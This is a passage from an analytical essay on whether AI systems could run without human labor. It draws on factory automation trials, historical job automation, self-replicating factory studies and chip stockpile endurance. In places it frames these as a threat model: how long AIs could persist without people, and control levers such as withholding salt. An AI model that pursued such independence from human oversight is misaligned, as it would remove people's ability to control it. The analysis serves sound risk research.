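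The robot uses programmed movements where the work is predictable and neural networks for gripping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the soldering iron. Each network needed less than 20 minutes of training data. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot performed 324 insertion and soldering operations on 108 motors. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, while an experienced worker takes 141.

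Two of the 324 operations failed, a success rate of 99.4% per operation. In both cases, a bent cable snapped into its hole and vibrated, and the robot registered it as fully inserted just before it slipped partly out. An operator found the faults in routine checks and corrected each in about 47 seconds. The two bad joints seem to have been on different motors, so about 98% of the motors were right the first time.

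With nobody there, those two failures would have lost two motors out of 108. Three other interruptions, which the running time leaves out, would have mattered more because the robot could not continue until someone came. The solder feeder jammed once, and twice the operator forgot to load cables. A person also had to bring new motors and take away finished ones every 12 to 15 minutes, so without people this well-automated station would have stopped within about a quarter of an hour.

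Kim and colleagues later added software that detects eight kinds of fault. The robot can recover from two of them by itself, including the one that caused both failed operations. For the other six, it stops and waits for a person. In tests, the software missed 22% of soldering failures, so operators still have to inspect the motors.

How much a breakdown matters depends on how the machines are connected. Suppose a plant has 100 machines, each of which breaks down at random once a year on average, and only a person can restart them. One breakdown stops the whole plant if the machines form a single line, but only one machine if they work independently.

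| Time without people | Chance that a single line is still running | Share of independent machines still running |
|---|---|---|
| One night (12 hours) | 87% | 99.9% |
| A weekend (60 hours) | 50% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0.03% | 92% |
| One year | almost zero | 37% |

This may be why lights-out production is most common in machining, where each cell can make parts without waiting for the others. Thirty days without people is plausible for a hall of such cells, but it would be remarkable for a long chain of machines. Fabs are in between, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps but a large fab has several machines for many of them. Spare machines and stocks of half-finished goods between steps would also help a long chain keep running.

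Even in the best case, the loss from removing people grows the longer they are away. A plant of independent machines would lose almost nothing overnight but nearly two-thirds of its capacity after a year. A successful night shift therefore shows even less about whether a plant still needs people than the month-long trial considered earlier.

### Why companies stop short

Cost is part of the explanation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to buy. In the model, each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, while less human work is left to save.

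Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on inspectors, and a vision system that does half their work costs $50,000 a year. Each further halving of the human work costs twice as much as the one before. Going from a half to a quarter saves $250,000 in wages and costs $100,000, so the firm does it. Going from a quarter to an eighth would save $125,000 and cost $200,000, so the firm stops there. If a thousand such firms shared the costs, each would keep automating until people did less than 1% of the work, but none would automate all of it.

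Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision. They found that for firms acting alone, it is worthwhile to automate work representing about 11% of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. When many firms share a system, far more automation is worthwhile, and the system typically does the large majority of a task.

The inspectors in this example stay because replacing them costs more than employing them. If they left, the vision system could still judge the difficult parts but would make more mistakes.

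The operator at the Korean motor plant also stays partly because of cost. Kim and colleagues say a future version could include an automatic cable feeder. This would save only part of one person's time, since the operator can also run another machine and test finished motors while the robot solders. Kim and colleagues estimate that having the operator do this extra work would raise output at that stage of production by 81 to 99%, but output for the whole factory by only about 5%.

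The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different reason in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they seldom use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

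TSMC's technicians fit this description. Those who monitor production use up to 25 computer systems, respond to alarms, and may have to memorize more than 50 defect codes for their part of the process. Their training takes six to nine months, even though the job requires only a high school diploma and some work experience. Loading components at Xiaomi doesn't fit the description at all. The jobs left in automated plants are a mix of work that is too difficult to automate and work that people do so cheaply that automating it isn't worthwhile.

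Companies can also automate too much. Elon Musk wanted Tesla's car factory to be an "alien dreadnought", so automated that it would hardly need people. In April 2018, with Model 3 production far behind schedule, he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. On an earnings call the following month, he described a robot for placing fiberglass mats on battery packs. It kept failing to pick up the fluffy mats, a task that is easy for human hands, and repeatedly stopped the line. Tesla then tested a car without the mats, found that the cabin was no noisier, and dropped them.

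A failed attempt to automate a job doesn't necessarily mean the job needs a person. A survey of the plant that spring could have listed placing the mats as a job that robots couldn't do, when the job was unnecessary.

### Telling cheap jobs from impossible ones

The people who remain in an automated factory may therefore be there because they cost less than machines, rather than because machines can't do their jobs. The reason they remain affects how long the dependence will last more than how complete it is today. If Xiaomi's loaders all left tomorrow, the lines would stop once the components ran out, even if a supplier already sold a suitable loading machine. But Xiaomi could probably replace the loaders with machines within months. A job that can't be automated without redesigned equipment might last several more years, and nobody can predict how long a job will last if automating it requires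 an invention.

Comparing plants is one way to tell these cases apart. In FANUC's motor parts factory, an automated warehouse supplies the workpieces and robots load them, so at least some loading can be automated. Reels of tiny phone components may be harder to handle than metal blanks, but probably not by much.

If people do a job only because they are cheap, firms should automate it when pay rises or workers become scarce. Low pay probably doesn't explain why people still do maintenance in chip plants, since a technician's pay is small compared with the cost of an idle machine or a contaminated batch of wafers. Chipmakers have had strong reasons to automate this work for years and have barely started. That suggests the work is hard to automate, though the difficulty could still be the one SEMI describes, because a single chipmaker can't easily make all its suppliers redesign their machines.

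Three rival chipmakers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, are now working on that obstacle by cooperating on charging standards for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). SK hynix plans an autonomous fab by 2030 (Asia Business Daily, 2026, *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*), three years earlier than the survey's average forecast for maintenance. The company says AI has already cut the time for work such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, but here AI is assisting engineers rather than replacing them.

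Robot trials should provide better evidence. GlobalFoundries will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in its fabs in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its fabs, and that preventive maintenance will probably be the team's first target. If a robot can service today's machines without help, even at a tenth of a technician's speed, people have kept that job because they do it better or more cheaply. If it succeeds only on redesigned machines, SEMI is right that the design of today's machines is the obstacle. If it fails on both, the obstacle is the robot's own limitations.

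The most useful evidence would be a record like the one from the motor plant, listing every fault, how often it occurred, whether the robot detected it, and whether the robot could recover without a person. The best candidates for the last human tasks would be handling the faults that still needed a person after several years of trying to automate recovery.

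## How long the last human jobs lasted in industries that automated

Robot trials in chip plants will take years to produce results, but some industries automated a job long enough ago that we can see when the last people left it. People kept working in telephone exchanges, elevators and locomotives for decades after machines could first do their jobs or make them unnecessary. We need to know why they stayed before we can draw conclusions about dependence on human labor.

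### Telephone operators

Telephone operators used to connect calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced this work with automatic switches. Almon Strowger invented the first automatic switch in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, operated until 1978.

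For much of the first thirty years, the switches weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found neither better service nor much of a saving. The machines didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. AT&T also had to change much of the business built around the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who had the wrong number. In a large city, a telephone number consisted of the exchange's name and four digits, so customers couldn't dial it until AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial. The company also had to replace handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

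Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a firm in which one shared task, such as switching calls, is part of every activity. Automating the shared task cuts an activity's cost by α/2, and automating the activity's own task cuts it by another α/2. The cost falls by a further β if people do both tasks or machines do both. Suppose an activity would cost 1 without any of these savings, α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity then costs 0.85 if people do both tasks, 0.90 if the firm automates only the shared task, and 0.65 if it automates both. Partial automation would raise costs, so the firm automates nothing until it can afford to automate all the tasks together.

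Over the next sixty years, when a town automated depended more on its size. *Q* subscribers have *Q*(*Q*−1)/2 possible connections between them, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers but only about 100,000 for 450. The cost of manual switching therefore rose much faster than the number of customers, and automation saved far more in cities than in villages. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it automated.

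AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain the delay. Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976, and Australia closed its last in 1991.

In any one town, the change to dial telephones was abrupt. Most of the places studied in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* were small enough for everyone to switch at once. The paper finds that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators dropped swiftly and permanently by 50 to 80%. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies.

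Apart from repairs, a town's local calls depended completely on operators until the day its exchange was automated, and hardly at all afterward. The country's dependence declined over decades as one town after another changed over. If every operator had walked out in 1940, local calls would have continued in roughly 60% of AT&T's system. If the exchanges had formed a single chain, like the steps in making a chip, the system would have provided no service without operators until 1978.

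### Elevator operators

Elevators are a popular example of a technology that had to wait for public trust. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and walked back out. In his account, passengers took more than fifty years to accept it. Manufacturers added a soothing recorded voice and a big red stop button, and ran advertisements showing children pressing the buttons.

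Distrust was only part of the problem. The historian Lee Gray writes in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that early push-button elevators suited private houses and small apartment buildings. According to another part of the series, each could serve only one passenger or group at a time. Office towers needed several fast cars that shared calls. Otis applied for a patent on such a system in 1925, but passengers had to work the doors themselves. Otis's other designs from that year kept an operator to start the car and handle the doors.

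Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Nichols works for Otis and evidently doesn't count the small push-button elevators. Working the doors may therefore have been one of the last tasks that kept an operator in the car, though the Depression, the war and nervous passengers could also explain part of the wait after 1925. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, operators stayed both because they still did essential work and because they made passengers feel safe.

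In September 1945, New York's elevator operators went on strike. Henn reports that one and a half million office workers couldn't get to work. The strikers and the building owners agreed to arbitration on the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers’ Strike* (1945). The strike showed how much power the operators had, but it also led owners to demand elevators that could run without them.

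Once such elevators were available for tall buildings, the number of operators fell fairly quickly. According to their union's president, New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a drop of more than 70%.

A few elevator operators still worked in 2023 at five subway stations in upper Manhattan, where some riders descend 180 feet. The transit agency wanted to move them to cleaning jobs and said that new elevators with better security and communications made this possible, according to Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations*. Their union, TWU Local 100, sued under laws that require public hearings and protect disabled people, and the court ordered the agency to keep the 27 operators. The judge reasoned that removing them would close off access to the stations, according to Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators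 in Place With Order* (2023). The dispute was about what riders were entitled to, since the elevators could evidently run without an attendant.

### Firemen and train attendants

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the fire burning and the boiler supplied with water. Diesel locomotives don't run on steam, so they eliminated the fireman's main task. But in 1937 American railroads signed an agreement with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels. By the early 1950s diesels outnumbered steam locomotives, and firemen were still riding on the diesels.

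The union argued that trains needed a second person in the cab to keep lookout and check the engines. A Canadian royal commission rejected that argument for freight and yard work in the late 1950s. In the United States, Congress sent the dispute to arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators allowed railroads to eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Freight trains kept running after thousands of firemen had left. The union fought to get the jobs back until 1972, when it agreed to let the railroads phase most of them out as firemen retired or became engineers.

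London's Docklands Light Railway still has an attendant on every train, although the trains have driven themselves since the line opened in 1987. The attendant helps passengers, closes the doors, and can drive the train if the automatic system fails. The metro in Lille, France, has run without staff on board since 1983, with platform doors that keep passengers off the track. Docklands trains need attendants because of the line's design. If all the attendants left, the trains would wait at the platform with their doors open.

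### Why people stayed

| Work | When machines could first do it or make it unnecessary | When most of it was automated | When the job ended | Main causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting local calls, AT&T | 1889 | by 1940 | 1978 | technical difficulty until about 1917, then mostly cost |
| Operating elevators, United States | 1890s in small buildings, about 1950 in towers | by 1963 in New York | a few left in 2023 | technical difficulty and trust, then law |
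| Firing locomotives, United States | 1920s, with the first diesels | early 1950s | phased out after 1972 | labor agreements |
| Attending trains, Docklands | 1983, in Lille | 1987 | still exists | design of the line, passenger service |

Of these causes, only technical difficulty makes people irreplaceable. Before about 1917, a large city that lost its operators would have lost its telephone service, and no available machine could have restored it to the same standard.

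When people remain in a job because of the cost of automating it, like those who load components at Xiaomi's phone factory, the industry does depend on them but could easily automate their work. For example, Catalina's local calls would have stopped without operators, but AT&T could have installed an automatic exchange there decades earlier.

Custom, trust, laws and contracts can keep people in a job after a machine can do the work without them. An automatic elevator still runs when its operator goes home, so the removal loss for that task is already about zero, even though the operator is still paid. The same would be true of an AI system that could act alone but was legally required to wait for a human signature.

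Much of the delay in these histories therefore didn't come from companies needing human labor, or came from a need they could have ended by buying existing equipment. Technical difficulty accounts for roughly the first 28 of the 89 years between Strowger's invention and the end of manual switching at AT&T, and for none of the 35 years that the firemen's agreement lasted.

This weakens but doesn't eliminate the case for expecting AI to need people for a long time just because machines spread slowly. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense requires machines to be in place, so a supplier that kept its workers because they were cheap could delay it just as a missing invention could. Lee's expectation that firms will automate most of a job and hire a person for the rest fits the small telephone exchanges well but fits the firemen poorly, since they had hardly any work left to do.

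### One occupation in 271

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* attributes 32 losses to falling demand and five to obsolescence, though it gives the 1950 total as 270 rather than Bessen's 271.

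Bessen's explanation is that automation is almost always partial. During the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more. He also points to 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, that researchers in 2013 judged fully automatable. None had been fully automated when he wrote three years later, though that is a very short time compared with how long the telephone industry took to automate.

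The count is good evidence that machines rarely eliminate a whole occupation, but weaker evidence that people remain necessary, because an occupation can survive through cheap labor, custom or a contract. It can also survive by changing, as with telephone operators, who still exist although machines now do the switching that once defined the job. The period Bessen studied ended in 2010, when no machine could learn a wide range of tasks, so his result may be a poor guide to general-purpose AI and robots.

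### Repairers, and endings nobody recorded

None of these industries became independent of human labor, which limits what we can learn from them. When a city switched to dial, AT&T cut its operators by nearly half but hired more mechanics, clerks and electrical engineers. Automatic elevators also need repairers. Fahmy (2026), in *One of the most sought after jobs in the city of AI?*, reports that elevator technicians in San Francisco earn $130,000 a year on average, and that the city's oldest elevators have few available parts and few people who understand how they work.

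Some of the last elevator operator jobs are in Chicago's Fine Arts Building, where people still drive the elevators by hand. The building plans to run these elevators through the end of 2026 and then replace them, ending the operator jobs, because parts cost too much and the last mechanic who services them is retiring, according to Elevator World's *The Closing of the Last Human Operated Elevators in Chicago*.

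Automation here shifted the industry's dependence from many operators to fewer mechanics, much as factories that bought electricity instead of tending their own boilers came to depend on other workers. These cases show how long a particular job can last once a machine can do it, but they can't show how an industry stops needing people.

The choice of cases is also biased toward slow endings. A court case over 27 elevator attendants makes the news, but hardly anyone writes the history of a task that vanished within a year. Bessen's count partly avoids this bias because it starts from a full list of occupations, not just the survivors. But a census lists jobs, so the count can miss tasks that disappear quickly within a job that continues. Feigenbaum and Gross expect automation to be simplest where a task has few links to other tasks, as when washing machines replaced laundering by hand. Historians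 rarely study such cases because little else had to change.

AT&T's transition was slow overall but usually fast within each city. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages to identify 688 American cities that had begun switching to dial by April 1940. In most of them, the work of connecting local calls passed from operators to machines from one day to the next.

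## Self-replicating factory studies and the problem of closure

AT&T and the railroads automated jobs while people elsewhere went on building and repairing the machines. Engineers who design self-replicating factories try to do without those people too. They have mostly planned such factories for the Moon and the asteroids, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. Nobody has built one, so all the figures come from design studies, but these are careful attempts to list everything a machine economy would have to do for itself.

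### A machine in a sea of parts

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could build a copy of itself. It moves through a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and tries another. Once it has joined the right parts into a second machine, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

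Skeptics had objected that a self-replicating machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its tape twice. It first follows the instructions on the tape, then copies the tape without interpreting it.

But this design leaves out how the parts are made. Von Neumann pointed out that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. In an extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete. An AI system that copies its files to a new server replicates in much the same way, because people have already built the server.

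### A factory grown from 100 tons

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a factory that a study team designed in the summer of 1980 to make its own parts from lunar soil instead of relying on a supply of ready-made ones. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, unfold into a disk 120 meters across, and make 100 tons of its own components in each working year.

| Part of the seed | What it does | Estimated mass (tons) |
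|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | extracts elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Fabrication plant | makes parts, wire and electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | puts machines together and mends them | 6–7 |
| Central computer | controls the factory | 2.2 |
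| Solar canopy | supplies electricity | 22 |

The total comes to between 63 and 146 tons, so 100 tons is plausible. But the team chose that figure partly because rockets could deliver it, as four Apollo missions could land roughly that much. They called their numbers crude and the design a proof of principle. The fabrication estimate is the loosest, and its low end of 137 kilograms can't include the three tons the team listed for making electronics.

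The team also allowed for some human labor. Operators on Earth could control the factory remotely, and it might be uneconomical without a few people on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

### Finding and closing the gaps

Engineers say a system has *closure* if it can make all of its own parts. Freitas and Zachary divide this into closure of matter, energy and information, which means the factory must process every material it needs, generate enough power in the right form, and control all the work. To test closure of parts, they imagine taking the whole factory apart. If the factory can't make every piece, it can't fully copy itself.

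A factory that can make all its parts may still make them too slowly to copy itself. Suppose a factory contains 10,000 ball bearings and can make 100 a year. It would take a century to make the bearings for one copy, and if 200 wore out each year, the factory couldn't even keep itself running. NASA's team therefore asked whether a factory could make all its parts, whether it could make enough of them, and whether it could make them fast enough.

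They asked these questions about eleven functions, from mining and assembly to repair, computing and power. Wherever the design falls short, the engineer adds a machine. But that machine has its own parts, so the engineer has to go through the list again. When no gaps are left, the engineer goes through it once more to remove surplus equipment. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where fixing one count changes others.

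The process ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind to make it. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts and each kind adds *r* more. The final number is

kinds of parts = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*)

That gives 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Using the same motors, shafts and bearings in many machines therefore brings a factory closer to closure than adding clever equipment does.

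An economy with people in it can achieve closure. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that American factories, taken together, can obviously produce more factories, since the existing ones had to come from somewhere. They count such a system as self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves open whether the system could run without people.

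For closure of information, they cite computer viruses as proof that machines can manage without people. This is much weaker evidence, because a virus carries instructions for copying itself but not for building a computer, so it too depends on a supply of ready-made parts.

### The last few percent

Closure of materials is the easiest kind to calculate. For each chemical element, Freitas and Zachary work out how much soil the factory has to process per ton of new factory:

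tons of soil = element's share of the factory ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar lowland soil is about 13% iron and 0.0014% copper, and the study assumes that the factory recovers 93% of each. A factory that was half iron and 0.1% copper would need about 4 tons of soil per ton of factory for the iron and 75 tons for the copper. The element that requires the most soil sets the total, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil.

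A factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 tons of soil for full closure, and one that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would need 2,984 tons. In both cases, 2 to 14 tons would be enough for over 90% closure. NASA's team found that the last few percent would take ten to a thousand times as much soil, and concluded that importing 5 to 10% of the factory might be cheaper.

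Engineers call the items that a self-replicating factory has to import "vitamins", because people also need small amounts of substances that their bodies can't make. Electronics top most lists because chips are far easier to ship than the plant that makes them. Freitas and Merkle cite the space researcher George Friedman's explanation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips.

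The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued in 1990 for importing parts that were complex but light, and copying only the heavy, repetitive ones. Participants in an earlier workshop he organized expected that they would also have to import a human repairer. According to Freitas and Merkle, they thought that people on Earth could control many jobs by radio, but that the technology of the time could not replace the repairer in every situation.

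Closure by weight can therefore be as misleading as the share of tasks automated. A factory that makes 96% of its own mass still depends completely on outside suppliers if the other 4% includes its only computer.

### Why imports grow with the factory

Near closure works worse the longer a factory grows. If the seed doubles every working year, which takes two calendar years in NASA's growth table, its imports double too:

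| Working year | Output (tons a year) | Imports at 96% closure (tons a year) | Imports at 99% closure (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 15 | 1,638,400 | 65,536 | 16,384 |

By the tenth working year, a factory that imports only 1% would have to bring in 512 tons, five times the mass of the original seed. To keep imports at one ton a year, the factory would have to halve the imported share every working year, reaching 99.998% closure by the tenth.

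A factory that stopped growing would need far less from Earth. If 5% of the original seed wore out each year and 1% of the replacements came from Earth, it would import 50 kilograms a year, and a one-ton store of parts would last twenty years. But Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires AIs to be able to keep adding copies of themselves, so they would face the problem shown in the table.

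### Starting crude and closing later

To get around the problem of closure, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting with machines that can't copy themselves. These weigh about 7.7 tons and make a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy because its alloys are poor. Later generations improve, and each takes over more of the work that people and factories on Earth did at first.

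| Generation | Who controls the machines | Where the electronics come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people, mostly by remote control | Earth, inside finished machines |
| 2 | people, by remote control | Earth, as finished units |
| 3 | people, with some trials of autonomy | 90% local, but chips from Earth |
| 4 | machines, under close supervision | 95% local |
| 5 | machines, under loose supervision | 99% local, including chips |
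| 6 | machines, almost entirely | 100% local |

In the slower version of the plan, the machines spend half their time on other work, such as experiments. That keeps the total mass of equipment near 100 tons until closure is almost complete, which prevents imports from growing rapidly. Metzger and colleagues calculate that landing 12 tons over about 20 years would be enough to end up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. At full speed, the plan requires 41 tons from Earth but ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots.

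The plan depends on how fast the machines work. If robots took three times as long to assemble things, the amount landed would rise to 83 tons, unless each generation was given more time. The 3D printers on sale at the time were so slow that each generation might have needed ten years, so the paper suggests casting many of the parts in molds.

A more serious weakness is that the percentages in the table are targets, not results. Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would be able to build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. The model assumes this progress and calculates how quickly industry could then grow, so it isn't evidence that the progress will happen.

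### Designing the chips away

The engineer Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), tries to avoid lithography. He argues that the only way to achieve closure is to use fewer materials, kinds of parts and manufacturing processes. He rules out a modern chip plant because it costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes.

Ellery's factory relies on iron, 3D printing and electric motors. Motors can drive pumps, drills, lathes and the printers themselves, so a factory that could print a motor could make most of its other machines. For electronics he chooses vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, and wires them into simple artificial neurons. He tested a circuit of two such neurons on a small robot, which steered around obstacles.

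Ellery's team hadn't yet printed a working motor. The plastic parts of one early design produced too much friction, and the team had printed the steel layers of a later motor's core but not the whole motor. RepRap, a 3D printer that Ellery takes as a first step toward self-replication, could print only the plastic parts of a copy of itself. Nearly a decade later, in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery still described self-replication as a near-term capability.

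Vacuum tubes could run a mine but would fail too often to run modern AI. The most durable tube that Ellery mentions worked in a BBC transmitter for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If tubes that lasted as long as the BBC's replaced them one for one, about 340,000 tubes would fail every hour.

Ellery also deliberately keeps the factory dependent on Earth for salt, which provides the sodium and chlorine it needs to make some of its materials. Both elements are scarce on the Moon, so people could stop the machines from multiplying out of control by withholding the salt.

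Since the factory recycles its salt, this would limit new copies more than it would hamper existing machines. It would also work only while the machines couldn't get salt elsewhere. According to NASA, lunar lowland soil is 0.29% sodium and 0.0026% chlorine, so machines that could process enough of it might eventually make their own salt.

### Closing the loop on Earth

For AI on Earth, closure would have to cover the whole economy that makes chips, electricity, metals and robots. In some ways closure is easier on Earth than on the Moon, because ores are richer, nothing has to travel by rocket, and every necessary machine already exists somewhere.

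But lunar engineers can leave chips until last, because Earth can supply them in the meantime. Chips are the hardest item to make, and an AI population needs more of them than of anything else because it consists of software that runs on them. It therefore can't treat them as a minor import or replace them with something simpler.

An AI economy on Earth imports human work from outside the system, and its need for that work grows in the same way as the lunar factory's need for imports. Suppose an AI economy needs only 10,000 people, a number in the range Cotra can imagine. If the economy doubles ten times and the human work per machine stays the same, it will need about 10 million. To keep the number at 10,000, machines would have to take on half of the remaining human work with every doubling. A fast-growing AI economy would therefore either run short of people or have a strong reason to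 replace them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A factory also needs the know-how to run itself. NASA's team estimated that a complete description of their lunar seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, more than a third of it for a map of the landing site. Storage is clearly not the problem, since that would fit on a phone, but the estimate could include only what engineers knew how to specify.

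Lee's example of chip plants that lose their whole staff shows what such a file might leave out. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. In closure terms, the plants would still have their matter and energy but would lack information. Lee thinks the need for such knowledge may also be the main reason chip production is hard to expand in the United States.

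Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on this knowledge by then. But the training would have to happen while the experts were still working, so it is most likely to miss rare faults and those that only a few people know how to fix.

Trial and error, which Cotra also counts on, could fill such gaps, but slowly. A wafer can take two or three months to go through a plant, so if a mistake doesn't show up until the chip is finished, an AI could try again only about five times a year. It could test many settings at once on different wafers, which would help a lot in correcting a bad setting but less in fixing a broken machine.

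Chipmakers could test this without losing any staff. A company could give an AI system an existing plant and technicians who had never worked in one, and keep the experienced staff away. If the plant was making good chips again within a few months, the missing knowledge would be a minor obstacle. If it was still ruining most of its wafers after several years, Lee would be right that machines and textbooks aren't enough.

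## How long stockpiles and durable hardware could replace production

If every chip plant lost its workers tomorrow, AIs might still run for years on the chips already in data centers, as long as they had electricity and cooling. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency excludes living off stocks in this way, because stocks run out. But the AIs could keep going if they built the missing parts of the supply chain before that happened.

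Cotra argues that AI's dependence on people protects them against extinction. Large enough stockpiles would therefore weaken that protection. How much depends on how long the stocks would last and how long it would take to build what was missing.

### Measuring endurance

Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips, 5% of them fail each year, and there are 200,000 spares. Replacing the failures takes 50,000 spares a year, so the population stays at full strength for four years. After that, the number of working chips halves about every 14 years. If the AIs needed only half a million chips, they could last about 18 years without new production.

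Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, uses a general version of this calculation to measure how long a settlement in space could survive without deliveries:

endurance = (usable stock − minimum stock) ÷ (yearly use − yearly local production)

A settlement needs many different supplies and can last only until the first essential one runs out. Turyshev adds that after a breakdown, the settlers have to find the fault, isolate it and restore service before any stock they are drawing on runs out. AIs without people would likewise have to close each gap in the supply chain before the stock covering that gap runs out.

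By Denain and Rivière's estimates, four years would probably be enough to build a robot factory. Lee thinks restarting chip production might take decades, but the stock of chips would shrink slowly, and the AIs would still have about 450,000 after 20 years.

Partial production can extend endurance enormously. This table shows how long the 200,000 spares would last if the AIs could make some of the replacement chips themselves:

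| Replacement chips the AIs can make | Spares used per year | Endurance if spares keep perfectly | Endurance if 5% of stored spares go bad each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 4 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 10,000 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 99% | 500 | 400 years | 61 years |

Decay in storage hardly matters for a stock that will be used up within a few years, but it severely limits one meant to last for centuries. Many supplies decay faster than chips. Rubber seals harden and fuel degrades. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip plants put on wafers, often expires within a year, so AIs couldn't rely on a twenty-year stock of it.

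### How often AI chips fail

The 5% in the example is an assumption. Published failure rates for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

The most alarming figures are counts of interruptions to training. Meta reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29 a year for every 100 GPUs.

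Most of these interruptions probably don't destroy a chip. On a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions to hardware, but that includes cables, storage drives and network switches. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 newer GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of the failures produced GPU error codes, and the recommended remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the machine. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of ByteDance in which 22.7% of failures needed only a restart on the same hardware, and another study in which 73% did.

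According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

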